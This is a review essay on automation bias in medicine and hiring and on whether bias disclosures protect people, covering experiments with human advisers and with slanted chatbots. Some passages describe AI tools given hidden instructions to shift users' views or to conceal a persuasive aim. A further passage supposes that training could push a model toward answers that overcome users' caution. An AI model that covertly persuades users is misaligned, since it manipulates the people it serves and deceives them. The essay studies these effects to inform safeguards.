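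Without the hidden suggestions for comparison, researchers would have attributed all 55.8% to automation bias. Displaying the suggestions accounts for at most the 17-point difference, and even that might be chance because there were so few doctors (P = .09). The assistant helped overall. Doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it, though doctors without it could not consult any other reference, which they could do in ordinary practice. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

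In another study, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), 223 health professionals took part in a simulation and were much less accurate with wrong AI recommendations than with no AI help. The paper also reports that people defer more as the AI's output becomes harder to check. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, reports that doctors resisted a language model's explanations better than laypeople did, but they too deferred more if they saw the AI's recommendation before forming their own view.

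Some of this effect may have nothing to do with AI. Sánchez cites an experiment that gave doctors the same wrong advice, attributed to an AI for some and to a human expert for others. The advice harmed both groups' diagnoses to a similar extent. If so, labeling advice as AI-generated would do little to reduce the harm.

### Doctors who had learned about AI errors

Training should protect users if they go wrong because they don't know that an AI can make plausible mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the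 doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

Doctors who received unaltered AI recommendations scored an average of 84.9% on a rubric for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. These averages cover all six cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the loss on the three flawed ones averaged about 28 points. Use of the AI was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of doctors in each group consulted it.

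The trial shows that doctors can know AI makes errors and still accept particular ones. It doesn't show that the training was useless, because, as Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course, and untrained doctors might have done worse. The trial also had no group working without AI, so the difference between the groups again includes any benefit the other group got from good advice.

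Even so, a 20-hour course covers far more than a one-line disclaimer. If doctors who had practised evaluating AI output still followed planted errors, the words "AI can make mistakes" probably would not have protected them on their own. But users have no time to forget a warning shown at the moment of decision, whereas they may forget a course taken earlier.

### From the experiment to the clinic

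All of these experiments gave people wrong advice far more often than a good system would. The AI was wrong in 30% of its suggestions for Dratsch and colleagues' main set of images and in 28 of the 60 cases in the eye-tracking study. Researchers need errors to measure how people respond to them, but with these high error rates, the results don't estimate harm in ordinary use. If inexperienced radiologists kept the accuracy rates in the first table, they would rate about 62% of mammograms correctly with an AI that was wrong 30% of the time, but about 77% with one that was wrong 5% of the time.

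That calculation holds only if people respond to each error the same way however rare errors are, which is doubtful. People who see an AI fail repeatedly during an experiment may become suspicious of it, as they did in the studies of algorithm aversion. In a clinic where the AI is nearly always right, they have less reason to look for errors. The experiments may therefore overstate how often wrong advice does harm but understate how readily people follow it. The participants also knew that no patient would suffer from a mistake, which could have made them less careful or more willing to overrule the AI.

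Some deployed systems also make errors often. Sánchez describes an independent check of the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert system that hundreds of American hospitals had already adopted. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had used it routinely without recognising how poor it was, because each of them saw only one alert at a time. Checking individual alerts carefully doesn't reveal the error rate, so the hospital or the developer has to measure it.

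There is direct evidence of automation bias in patient care. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the error led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting. That is a substantial rate of harm per error, but clinicians still rejected the computer's mistake about three times in four, a better record than even the very experienced readers in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment.

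A trial in two Chinese hospitals had more reassuring results. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,069 patients to see a specialist with or without first using a chatbot called PreA. PreA asked about the patient's symptoms and history, then gave the specialist a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. For the other patients, the specialist's report gave only their age and sex.

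Tao and colleagues tested whether the 111 specialists were simply adopting the assessments of the chatbot, PreA. They reasoned that if so, the clinical notes for PreA's patients should look different from the others, so they checked whether a classifier could tell the two sets apart. It did little better than chance (an F1 score, which combines two measures of a classifier's accuracy, of 0.57; P = .81). Separate comparisons of history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment also found no significant differences. Although there was no detectable difference in the notes, 72 of the 111 specialists rated PreA useful for their decisions, and 63 of those 72 named its diagnostic suggestions as one of the most valuable features.

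Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that the doctors did not directly adopt the AI's content. It is good evidence that PreA did not change the notes in a large, systematic way. But if PreA usually reached the same conclusion as the specialist would have, even a doctor who copied it every time would leave notes that looked normal. Detecting automation bias would require finding the cases where PreA was wrong and checking what the specialists did with them, which the trial didn't do. The specialists read the reports for an average of 15 seconds, and their consultations were 28.7% shorter with PreA than without it, so automation bias remains possible.

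Breast screening provides a stronger test, because some missed cancers are found later. The MASAI trial in Sweden, which Sánchez reviews, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. If radiologists had missed many cancers because the AI had not marked them, more women should have developed symptoms before their next screening. The rate of these interval cancers was slightly lower with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76), though the difference could be due to chance.

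The MASAI result is consistent with the eye-tracking study. Readers could miss more of the few cancers that an AI overlooks and still find more cancers in total, since the AI marks others they would have missed. A hospital could therefore be right both to adopt the AI and to worry about automation bias, because women whose cancers the AI fails to mark may be worse off even though other women benefit.

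### Biased recommendations in hiring

Researchers studying medical errors can usually compare them with a correct diagnosis, but in hiring, the clearest sign of a biased AI is a pattern in its recommendations across applicants of similar quality. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose between job applicants with the help of simulated AI recommendations. They controlled the quality of the résumés and used names and memberships to indicate each applicant's race.

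People who worked without AI, or with recommendations that favoured no group, chose applicants of each race at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, people favoured it too, in up to 90% of choices where the bias was severe. In some conditions, even people who considered the recommendations poor or unimportant did this.

An employer who relies on people to correct a slanted hiring tool also faces the problem that the discrimination is visible only in the totals. A single recommendation to interview one qualified applicant instead of another may look reasonable, and a recruiter who accepts it has made no obvious mistake. The same difficulty arose with the sepsis alerts, but each of those patients eventually turned out to have sepsis or not.

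### What remains after the AI is gone

People may keep making a faulty AI's errors after they stop using it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) reports three experiments in which participants classified images in a simulated medical diagnosis task. Some had help from an AI that made the same systematic error throughout. These participants made that error more often than people who worked alone, which is ordinary automation bias. They kept making it when they continued the task without the AI.

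The participants were not clinicians, and the disease was fictitious. A trained doctor has prior knowledge to check the AI's pattern against and would later see some patients' outcomes. Still, the result makes sense if people treat an adviser's answers as examples to learn from. Without feedback, a user who accepts the same wrong classification many times may come to think it is correct. Her unaided judgement, which is supposed to catch the AI's bias, then contains the same bias. The earlier calculation of the ideal correction assumed that the doctor's errors were independent of the AI's, but long use of a biased system may gradually make that assumption false.

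A late warning would have the same problem. If a hospital discovers after a year that its AI has been underestimating risk in one group of patients, a notice on the screen can show doctors how to adjust the AI's next estimate, but it doesn't alert them that their own estimates may have shifted too. The hospital would need to separately check the decisions doctors make without the AI.

Professionals who use an accurate AI may lose the skill of working without it. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before the introduction to 22.4% in the three months after. van Zyl considers this the clearest real-world demonstration that AI support can weaken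 unaided performance. Sánchez is rightly more cautious, because the study had no control group and the patients may have differed between the two periods. If the effect is real, it would weaken the protection that experience seems to give.

### Whether the pair beats the better partner

The case for human oversight often rests on the hope that a person and an AI will catch each other's mistakes and so do better together than either would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 370 comparisons from 106 experiments. On average, human-AI combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

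The average combines cases with opposite results. Combining people with AI tended to beat either alone when the people were better at the task, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One plausible explanation is that people who are better at the task are also better at judging when the AI is wrong, while people who are worse at it reject much of the AI's good advice and keep some of its bad advice. Combinations also tended to do worse than the better of the two alone on decisions, such as diagnoses and forecasts, and did better when the task was to create something, such as a text. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

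A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, reported in the trade magazine Medical Economics, found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform the AI alone or whichever of the two performed better alone. The magazine attributes this partly to algorithm aversion, especially among highly trained experts. The expertise that helped the senior residents reject wrong estimates could therefore also lead specialists to reject correct ones.

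Doctors who use a language model can do much worse than the model does alone. In a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 doctors worked through complex written cases with their usual reference sources, and half of them could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that some doctors wrote poor prompts, held on to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but they did not test these explanations.

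If under-reliance was the main problem in Goh and colleagues' trial, a warning that GPT-4 makes mistakes would have made it worse, because the doctors were already gaining almost nothing from advice that was better than their own judgment. Qazi and colleagues' doctors relied too much on a closely related model. The two trials differed in many ways. For example, Goh and colleagues' doctors had to come up with their own questions for the model, while Qazi and colleagues' doctors were given ready-made recommendations.

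## What happens when human advisers disclose a bias

In most of the experiments with doctors and recruiters, the researchers had fixed the AI's advice in advance, so a warning could affect only the user. A human adviser who has to disclose a bias may change the advice in response. Most research on this concerns conflicts of interest, in which an adviser's personal interests conflict with her duty to the person she advises. A doctor has one if she owns part of the clinic to which she refers patients. Regulators and professional bodies often require disclosure, hoping that clients will then treat the advice more cautiously.

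### The jar of coins

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this hope with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, describes the experiment in full. Each of 147 students acted as either an adviser or an estimator for six jars, each worth between $10.01 and $27.06. Advisers examined the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators read one adviser's suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and wrote down their own estimate.

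Estimators earned $5 if they came within 50 cents of the jar's value, less if they were further off, and nothing if they missed by more than $5. Some advisers were paid on the same scale for the estimator's accuracy. The others earned more the further the estimate was above the true value, up to $5.50 if it was more than $5 too high. About half of the estimators with these conflicted advisers were told, in large bold type directly below the suggestion, that the adviser's pay depended on how high the estimate was.

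| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict undisclosed | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's figure | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between suggestion and estimator's figure | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
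| Adviser's pay | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised the conflicted advisers' suggestions by $4, but estimators discounted them by only about $2.50 more. With disclosure, estimators earned 21% less and advisers earned 24% more than without it. The differences in pay and the extra discounting narrowly missed statistical significance, but the increases in the suggestions and in the estimators' errors were significant.

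Estimators who saw the disclosure guessed $18.14 on average, almost exactly the $18.16 that the average jar held. Students tended to underestimate the jars, so inflated advice happened to push them towards the truth. The larger errors seem to have come from more scattered answers, probably because some estimators discounted the advice much more than others.

Cain's dissertation includes a second experiment that avoids this problem. 261 people estimated what four houses in Pittsburgh had sold for, each with the same adviser throughout. Advisers had extra information, such as the prices of comparable houses, and those in the disclosure group had to write out their conflict by hand. Disclosure raised conflicted advisers' average suggestion from $236,138 to $255,394, although the houses had sold for an average of only about $190,000. Estimators discounted this advice by about $25,600, compared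 with $11,200 without disclosure, and this time the difference was significant and in the right direction. They still earned over a third less with disclosure ($0.87 a house, compared with $1.37).

A rough calculation from these figures shows what disclosure might have done if the advisers had not reacted to it. If estimators had taken the same $25,600 off the suggestions of advisers who did not disclose a bias, their average estimate would have been about $210,500. If they had instead removed the same share of the exaggeration, about 40%, it would have been about $218,000. Both are closer to the true prices than the $221,209 that estimators reached without disclosure, so the warning itself was probably useful, and the harm came from the advisers' response to it.

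People may fail to correct for a bias even if they know its direction. Cain describes an unpublished experiment in which 112 students answered questions, such as the population of the United States, after seeing a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some students were told that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. Others were told that it was random, or that its source might be trying to influence them in one direction or the other. The figures strongly affected the students' answers, and the type of notice made no significant difference. The sample was small for a comparison of four notices, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that people will get the full theoretical benefit of being warned about a bias's direction.

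### Why disclosure can make advice worse

Cain and his co-authors propose two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. One is strategic exaggeration, in which an adviser inflates her advice because she expects the client to discount it. If she wants him to settle on $20 and expects him to take $4 off, she suggests $24. The other is moral licensing, in which disclosure relieves the adviser's guilt. She may normally feel bad about misleading a client, but biased advice can seem fair to her once he knows about her conflict. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined both mechanisms in later studies and treated each as a way disclosure can make advice more biased.

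Advisers could inflate a suggestion from either motive, but a choice they make in private has no strategic value. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) studied such a choice by having advisers recommend one of two prize lotteries to a stranger. The advisers got a turn only if the stranger took the worse lottery, and they could then pick either one. Of the advisers who got a turn, 33% of those who had not disclosed their conflict picked the better lottery, compared with 62% of those who had. Sah and colleagues suggest that the advisers who had not disclosed were trying to persuade themselves that they had not misled anyone, while disclosure made the others feel free to take the better lottery.

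The evidence for licensing in these experiments is limited. When Sah and colleagues repeated the test with larger prizes, the difference in advisers' private choices was smaller and not significant (44% against 65%). Disclosure also didn't significantly change how often advisers recommended the worse lottery in any of the four experiments that tested this. But these advisers could only recommend one lottery or the other, and most already recommended the worse one, so they had less room to exaggerate than the advisers who named a price.

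Moral licensing is also a broader theory, which holds that people who have behaved well feel freer to behave badly afterwards. In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024) tested it by repeating a random selection of published studies online with larger samples. Licensing appeared in 73% of the original findings but only 8% of the 25 replicated findings. Another 20% of the replicated findings showed the opposite, with good behaviour leading to more good behaviour. None of the situations that Donnelly and colleagues list involved disclosing a conflict of interest, so their results don't refute the licensing explanation of the coin experiment, but they remove much of the support the broader theory might have given it. Strategic exaggeration is a safer explanation because it requires only that the adviser wants the money and expects the client to be sceptical.

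### Following an adviser one trusts less

The lottery experiments mainly concerned the people who received the advice, whom Sah and colleagues called choosers. Choosers could see the prizes in both lotteries, which included gift cards and chocolate bars, so they didn't need an adviser to tell them which lottery was better. In a pilot test for the first experiment, 98% of people preferred the better one. In the disclosure groups, the adviser had to write on the advice form that she would get a prize only if the chooser took the worse lottery.

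In the first experiment, 42% of choosers took the worse lottery when the adviser did not disclose the conflict, and 76% took it when she did. Among choosers whose adviser had recommended the worse lottery, those who saw the disclosure trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice. But they also felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing.

| Share of choosers who took the worse lottery | No disclosure | Adviser discloses in person, chooser decides in front of her | Disclosure with a change to reduce pressure |
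|---|---|---|---|
| Small prizes | 42% | 76% | – |
| Larger prizes | 30% | 75% | – |
| Adviser knows more than the chooser | 55% | 82% | – |
| Third party discloses | – | 75% | 53% |
| Third party discloses, adviser knows | – | 77% | 60% |
| Third party discloses, adviser does not know | – | 77% | 43% |
| Chooser can reconsider after the adviser leaves | 21% | 71% | 41% |
| Chooser decides in private from the start | 12% | – | 42% |

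Sah and colleagues call one source of this pressure the panhandler effect. Once both people know that the adviser gains if the chooser takes the worse lottery, the disclosure works like a request for a favour. Many people give to a beggar who asks them directly but would cross the street to avoid being asked. Choosers likewise helped an adviser who was in front of them but were less willing to when they could decide alone.

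Refusing advice after a disclosure can also seem like an accusation. In an example from *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah), a doctor recommends a drug trial and discloses that she receives a fee for each patient she refers. A patient who declines might worry that she will think he is accusing her of putting the money first. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) reports evidence of this worry from three experiments with medical scenarios and a field experiment with real financial consequences.

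The changes in the table's last column support the idea that the pressure is social. When a third party disclosed the conflict instead of the adviser, choosers trusted the advice about as little, but fewer followed it. They followed it least often when they knew the adviser was unaware of the disclosure, since she could not then take a refusal personally. Time to reconsider also helped. When the adviser had disclosed her conflict and recommended the worse lottery, 43% of the choosers who first accepted it changed their minds after she left.

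None of these changes made disclosure better than silence. Even choosers who decided in private took the worse lottery more often after a disclosure than without one (42% versus 12%). The experiments may understate the value of disclosure, because choosers could see nearly all the prizes and did not need a warning to spot bad advice. A patient who cannot judge a treatment has more to learn from hearing about her doctor's fee. The choosers also had only small prizes to lose, but larger prizes didn't make those who received a disclosure more resistant to the advice, and real patients may have a long relationship with their doctor to protect.

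Disclosure can also raise trust. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that disclosure could make readers trust a blogger's expertise more and find the blogger more persuasive. Readers might reason that a company would pay only someone who knows the product. The effect was weaker when readers thought carefully about the disclosure. Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, describes both this effect and the pressure to comply with the advice, so a disclosure can strengthen an adviser's influence whether it raises or lowers trust.

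### Where disclosure has helped

The researchers assigned the conflicts in the coin and house experiments, so advisers could not get rid of them. Carnegie Mellon University notes in a summary of later work by Sah and Loewenstein that advisers in nearly all earlier studies also had conflicts they could not avoid. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict. Advisers who would have to disclose it were more likely to avoid it, and so gave less biased advice. Disclosure worked here because it gave advisers a reason to remove the bias, and clients did not have to correct for anything.

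Penalties and reputation may have a similar effect. Sah and colleagues cite an experiment by Church and Kuang in which disclosure reduced bias when clients could punish advisers, and one by Koch and Schmidt in which it did so when the same adviser and client dealt with each other repeatedly and reputation mattered. But disclosure still hurt the estimators in the house experiment, who kept the same adviser for four rounds and learned the true prices along the way. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, gave advisers in a new coin-jar experiment a reputation to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, and may be unnecessary if advisers have to compete for clients.

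Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of the encouraging experiments are unrealistic. They say disclosure works best in laboratories where it is unusually clear that the adviser is deliberately lying, because a client who knows that can reject the advice. Doctors with a conflict of interest may sincerely believe their biased advice, which is often partly right, so a patient has to decide how much of it to accept. Cain expects disclosure to be most useful to experienced clients, such as institutional investors, who have some idea how much to discount.

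Evidence from real laws is mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reviews studies of laws that require drug companies' payments to doctors to be made public. In Massachusetts, such a law reduced prescriptions of both branded and generic antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. The drop in generics is hard to explain as a simple removal of bias, because less promotion of branded drugs might have been expected to increase the use of cheaper equivalents. The federal law had little effect on average payments but concentrated larger payments on fewer doctors. A study comparing states found that public disclosure reduced payments to doctors who accepted less than $100 but increased payments to those who accepted more.

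### Flattery that people see through

A conflict of interest is often invisible until someone discloses it, but people can usually recognise crude flattery without a warning. Chan and Sengupta's *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010) tested whether recognising flattery protects people from it. According to their university, HKUST, 55 students in one study received a leaflet full of blatant compliments from a fictional department store. Chan and Sengupta measured the students' instant reactions to the store and their considered opinions, then asked three days later about their attitudes and whether they intended to shop there.

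Scientific American reports that participants recognised the store's ulterior motive. They corrected for the flattery in their considered opinions, but their instant reactions remained more favourable. According to the summary in the American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals*, the instant reactions also had more influence on what followed. An opinion survey would therefore have missed part of the flattery's effect. However, the experiment measured intentions to shop, and influencing what people intend to do is a weaker form of influence than changing what they buy.

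### From human advisers to AI

Some of these effects depend on the adviser's motives, and those are the least likely to carry over to AI. A notice below a chatbot's answer is usually part of the page rather than the model's input, so it can't change the answer. There is also no good evidence that an AI feels guilt that a notice could relieve. An AI with a fixed slant would then resemble the adviser in the house-price calculation who doesn't react to disclosure. Warning people about the AI might do more good than giving them the same warning about a human adviser, but this is an inference from experiments on people.

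Training could still produce something like strategic exaggeration. Suppose a developer trains a model to give answers that users accept, and a warning makes those users discount its advice. Training might then favour more emphatic answers because they would better overcome the users' caution, even if the model did not understand the warning or intend to defeat it. This is also an inference.

Developers have motives, and they decide how much effort to put into removing a bias. A company might consider its duty done once it has shown users a notice, much as an adviser may feel that a warned client can look after himself. The coin experiment does not show that companies behave this way, and the failed replications are a reason to be cautious about any argument based on moral licensing. But a developer could also stop at a notice without feeling morally licensed, simply because a notice costs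 less than fixing the model.

Sah and Loewenstein's work on avoidable conflicts suggests how a notice could reduce bias. If developers had to publish the size and direction of each product's bias, customers could switch to a less biased rival, which would give developers a reason to reduce it. The warning "AI can make mistakes" creates no such incentive if every competitor displays it too.

Insufficient discounting is more likely to carry over to AI, because anchoring doesn't depend on a relationship with the adviser. The experiment on warning labels and personal conflicts provides some direct evidence, since the label lowered participants' trust in the chatbot without reliably reducing its influence. The effect of insincere flattery may also carry over, because a compliment can be pleasant whether a person or a program wrote it.

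Pressure to comply should usually be weaker with AI. The notice tends to come from the interface rather than the adviser, the user can often decide alone, and a chatbot has no obvious need for the user's help. Similar conditions reduced pressure in the lottery experiments. This is an inference, however, and the pressure might persist in conversation. A user who has spent an hour with a friendly chatbot may feel rude rejecting its suggestion, particularly if the chatbot itself discloses the bias in the first person. A developer could test this by randomly assigning users to see the same disclosure either in the chatbot's message or in the margin.

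At work, the pressure may come from other people. A radiologist doesn't need to worry about offending the software, but her hospital may have paid a lot for it, and her head of department may be able to see every time she overrides it. She might then follow advice she distrusts rather than explain herself.

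## Warnings that an AI is slanted

It should be easier to warn people about a slanted AI than about a human adviser with a conflict of interest, because the AI has the same slant for every user and usually can't react to the warning. But two experiments published in early 2026 got opposite results on whether such warnings work. In one, people who wrote essays with a biased autocomplete tool shifted their opinions in the direction of its bias whether or not the researchers warned them. In the other, people who discussed economics with a chatbot changed their minds much less if they had first read a warning about its political slant.

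### Biased help with writing

The autocomplete experiment grew out of an earlier one, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). In it, 1,506 people replied to a post on a mock-up of the discussion site Reddit that asked whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. For the others, the language model GPT-3 suggested how to continue whenever they paused for three-quarters of a second. Hidden instructions made it argue either that social media was good or that it was bad, even if the participant was arguing the opposite. The suggestions affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Jakesch and colleagues call this latent persuasion, in which the tool makes one view easier to express than the other without setting out a case for the user to judge.

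*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 2,582 people in total, that tested five other topics and added warnings. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the tasks. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. One group wrote unaided. A second saw suggestions of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept with the tab key. A third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without the tool.

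People who used the tool ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the unaided group, on a scale from 1 to 5. The list had a weaker effect, so new information can't be the whole explanation. Repetition may account for some of the difference, because the list appeared once, before the writing, while the suggestions appeared repeatedly. The shift also occurred among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggested words. Because these users turned down every argument for testing, they were probably more opposed to it than average, which would make a shift in its favour harder to find among them.

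In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how much each person's opinion changed. Opinions shifted towards the tool's side among people who used it, but did not shift among those who wrote alone.

Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of users called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the tool had influenced their thinking. Williams-Ceci and her co-authors therefore expected a warning to help, since it would tell users about a bias that most had not noticed. They warned some participants before the writing and told others about the bias straight afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift in participants'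 views.

Accounts of the warning differ. Science News compares it to the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes", and Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* describes it as warning of possible misinformation. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that they had asked people to be careful because the AI would be, or had been, biased. None of these descriptions mentions the direction of the bias. The warning therefore seems to have been close to the "may be biased" notice in the earlier calculation, which would help even an ideal user very little.

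### A warning about the other party

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested warnings about a chatbot that openly disagreed with its users. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one of six beliefs that orthodox academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. In a three-round conversation, ChatGPT tried to persuade each participant of the economists' view. The researchers told it to be as persuasive as possible without making anything up.

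A quarter of the participants saw no warning. Another quarter read a general one, which said that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to balance them and advised treating them as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". The other two groups read that ChatGPT's training material leaned towards the party they opposed, so Republicans read about a liberal skew and Democrats about a conservative one. One of these groups got a stronger warning, which added facts about Sam Altman, the head of the company that makes ChatGPT, and a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party. Republicans in this group learned that he had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and Democrats that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund.

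Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points with the lighter party warning and 0.86 with the strong one, so the warnings reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%. The share of people who gave up the belief completely was 34.4% without a warning and 22.1% with the strong one. The 23% and 28% figures may be too low, because not all of the 1.20-point drop was persuasion. Participants qualified by endorsing a belief at least moderately, and some would have endorsed it less strongly the second time without any conversation.

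The undirected warning had no detectable effect, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a reduction of up to about 17%. Both party warnings worked significantly better than the undirected one. The difference between the two party warnings is small compared with the uncertainty in each, so the facts about Altman may have added little.

To see how the warnings worked, DiGiuseppe and Robison had another language model compare pairs of transcripts and pick the one in which the participant was more argumentative, or more dismissive. They turned these choices into a score for each person. People who had seen the strong warning wrote more and argued more than the control group. They seem to have listened in order to object, since there was little sign that they gave up on the conversation or dismissed the chatbot's points.

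Participants who saw the strong party warning also found the chatbot less persuasive, were less willing to have an AI challenge their opinions again, and trusted AI chatbots slightly less. The warning therefore lowered both people's opinion of the chatbot and its influence on them, whereas the two did not change in the same direction in the experiment with labels on agreeing chatbots.

### Direction, party and purpose

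The gap between the undirected warning and the party warnings doesn't clearly support the earlier calculation, in which most of the benefit came from stating the direction of the bias, because the party warnings also told people that the AI was against their side. A participant might have resisted because she knew which way to adjust, or because she didn't want to concede a point to the other party.

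Neither explanation fits the results very well. Suppose a Republican who believes in rent control reads that ChatGPT leans left, and the chatbot then argues against rent control, a position more common on the right. If she were correcting for a leftward lean, she should find the argument more convincing, since it goes against the supposed bias. Yet the warnings had their effect whether or not a participant's mistaken belief matched their party's usual position. Participants seem to have trusted the chatbot less overall rather than correcting for a bias in a known direction. Party feeling doesn't fully explain the results either, because DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significantly larger effect among the strongest partisans or among people who most distrusted the other party, although comparisons between subgroups are less precise.

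Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested the effect of disclosing the direction of an AI's slant separately from a general warning, with no mention of parties. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot instructed to change their political views. The general warning explained that language models can make honest mistakes, that people can also "prompt" them to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may stress one side of an issue. In the second experiment, which covered 15 issues such as the minimum wage and the death penalty, some participants also read which side their chatbot would argue for.

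In that experiment, the general warning reduced the change in people's views by 3.2 points on a 100-point scale, and the warning that also gave the direction of the slant reduced it by 3.5. Each figure has a margin of error of more than three points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Still, there is no sign that giving the direction added much, probably because a user who argues with a chatbot can tell which way it leans from its first reply. By contrast, the doctor in the calculation can't tell from a single risk score whether the AI's scores usually run high. Stating the direction may help more with scores, labels and autocomplete, where the slant is hard to see.

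Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings cut persuasion by 48% overall, but that figure depends on how the results are pooled. Their pooled reduction was 2.1 points, from a pooled shift of 8.4 points without a warning, or about a quarter. The two averages weight the topics differently, so a quarter is no more exact than 48%. It is clearer that the warnings reduced persuasion than by how much. Participants became harder to persuade, but their general trust in generative AI did not fall significantly. The usual worry is that warnings will lower trust without making people harder to persuade.

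This general warning worked and the undirected one in the economics experiment did not, although neither gave a direction. One difference is that Orchinik and Rand's warning mentioned a purpose, which was that the AI might be trying to persuade. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) provides better evidence that purpose matters. In this study, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that presented itself as outreach from a campaign. Each conversation was about one of 60 policy issues, chosen because AI had already proved persuasive on them. One group saw no notice. Another saw a card and a permanent banner that identified the chatbot as an AI. The third saw the same information and also learned that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion, which position it would defend, and that it would conceal its aim. Their card quoted the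 instructions.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no notice, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the full disclosure. The label failed even though 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it, because it gave them no new information. In every group, including the one without a label, 98 to 99% of people realised that they were talking to an AI. With the full disclosure, participants reported more counterarguing, found the conversation more manipulative and felt colder towards the chatbot, though they were not significantly angrier. The server that ran the chatbot did not receive information about which notice each person saw, so the AI could not make up for the disclosure by pushing harder, which the advisers in the coin experiment did.

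| Experiment | What the notice told users | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues, autocomplete | The AI will be, or was, biased | No reduction |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison, economics | AI may be biased despite efforts to balance it | No detectable reduction |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison, economics | Its training material leans towards the other party | Down 23% |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison, economics | The same, with facts about the company's head | Down 28% |
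| Orchinik and Rand, political issues | AI can have instructions to persuade | Down 46% on the authors' pooling |
| Orchinik and Rand, political issues | The same, with the side it will argue for | Little different from the general warning |
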